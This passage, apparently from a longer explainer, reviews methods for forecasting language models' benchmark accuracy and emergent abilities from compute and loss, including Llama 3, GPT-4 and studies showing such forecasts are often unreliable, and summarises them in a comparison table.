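Snell and colleagues tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammar. In the best cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. The method addresses emergence more directly than the observational laws do, since it works even when prompted models score no better than chance. But a fourfold increase in compute is smaller than many developers' increase from one generation to the next. Larger open models had already passed all four tests, so Snell and colleagues were predicting jumps that were already known. The method also needs enough examples of the task to train on, which may not exist for a dangerous or entirely new ability.

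### From compute to loss to score

Developers planning a training run often forecast benchmark accuracy in two steps. They first use small runs to predict the loss on the correct answers. This loss usually falls smoothly with compute. They then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes such a forecast by Meta. The small runs used up to 10²² FLOP, and the largest Llama 3 model used about 3,800 times as much. The forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low. However, the second curve included results from Llama 2 models, whose accuracy had already risen much of the way. The small runs alone would have provided no data for that part of the curve.

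Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted the loss from both N and D. Their small models used about 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points of the actual accuracy. They presented the questions in a format that lets small models beat chance, so the forecasts did not have to extrapolate from a range where accuracy was flat.

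The second step is usually the weaker one because, as with greedy decoding, the loss on the correct answer doesn't determine whether the model ranks that answer first. A forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming ability directly from compute, without first predicting the model's loss. It fitted a power law to the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is how often a model's attempts at a problem succeed. Suppose this average halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 then correspond to typical pass rates of 2, 14, 37 and 61 percent, so the pass rate rises steeply while the average declines steadily. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped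 the rest by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

### How often forecasts fail

Developers are more likely to report successful forecasts than failed ones. In their 2025 paper *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed a broader sample of published results, covering 46 tasks. They found a regular relationship between pretraining loss and task performance in only 39 percent of cases. In the rest, performance jumped, changed direction, got worse as loss fell or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the pattern.

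The result shows that a few well-behaved benchmarks are poor evidence about tasks in general. The 39 percent isn't a success rate for every forecasting method, though, because a task with a sudden rise counts as irregular here even when an S-shaped curve might predict the rise.

Owen (2024) forecast BIG-Bench results across a tenfold increase in compute and found an average error of 6 points for the combined score on a hard subset and 18 points for individual tasks. Combined scores are easier to forecast because errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but claims of emergence are usually about a single task.

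| Forecast | Axis | How far ahead | Error | Was a jump predicted before anyone saw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Ability score | 2 to 51 times, to the midpoint | 6 to 11 points | No, though newer models later tested the formulas |
| Snell and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Up to 4 times the compute | Accurate in some cases | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Compute, then loss on answers | 3,800 times the compute | Slightly too low | No, older models had shown the rise |
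| Bhagia and colleagues | N and D, then loss on answers | About 100 times the compute | Within 2 points | No, the tasks had no jump |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Compute | At least 1,000 times the compute | Small for most groups | Recorded in advance, but smaller models already solved some problems |
| Owen | Compute | 10 times the compute | 18 points per task | No |
| Lourie and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Not a forecast | Regular trend on 39% of tasks | No |

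OpenAI's GPT-4 report also includes a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, given examples in which good bets lost and bad bets won. Before GPT-4, OpenAI's larger models did worse on this task than its smaller ones, perhaps because they gave more weight to the result. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.
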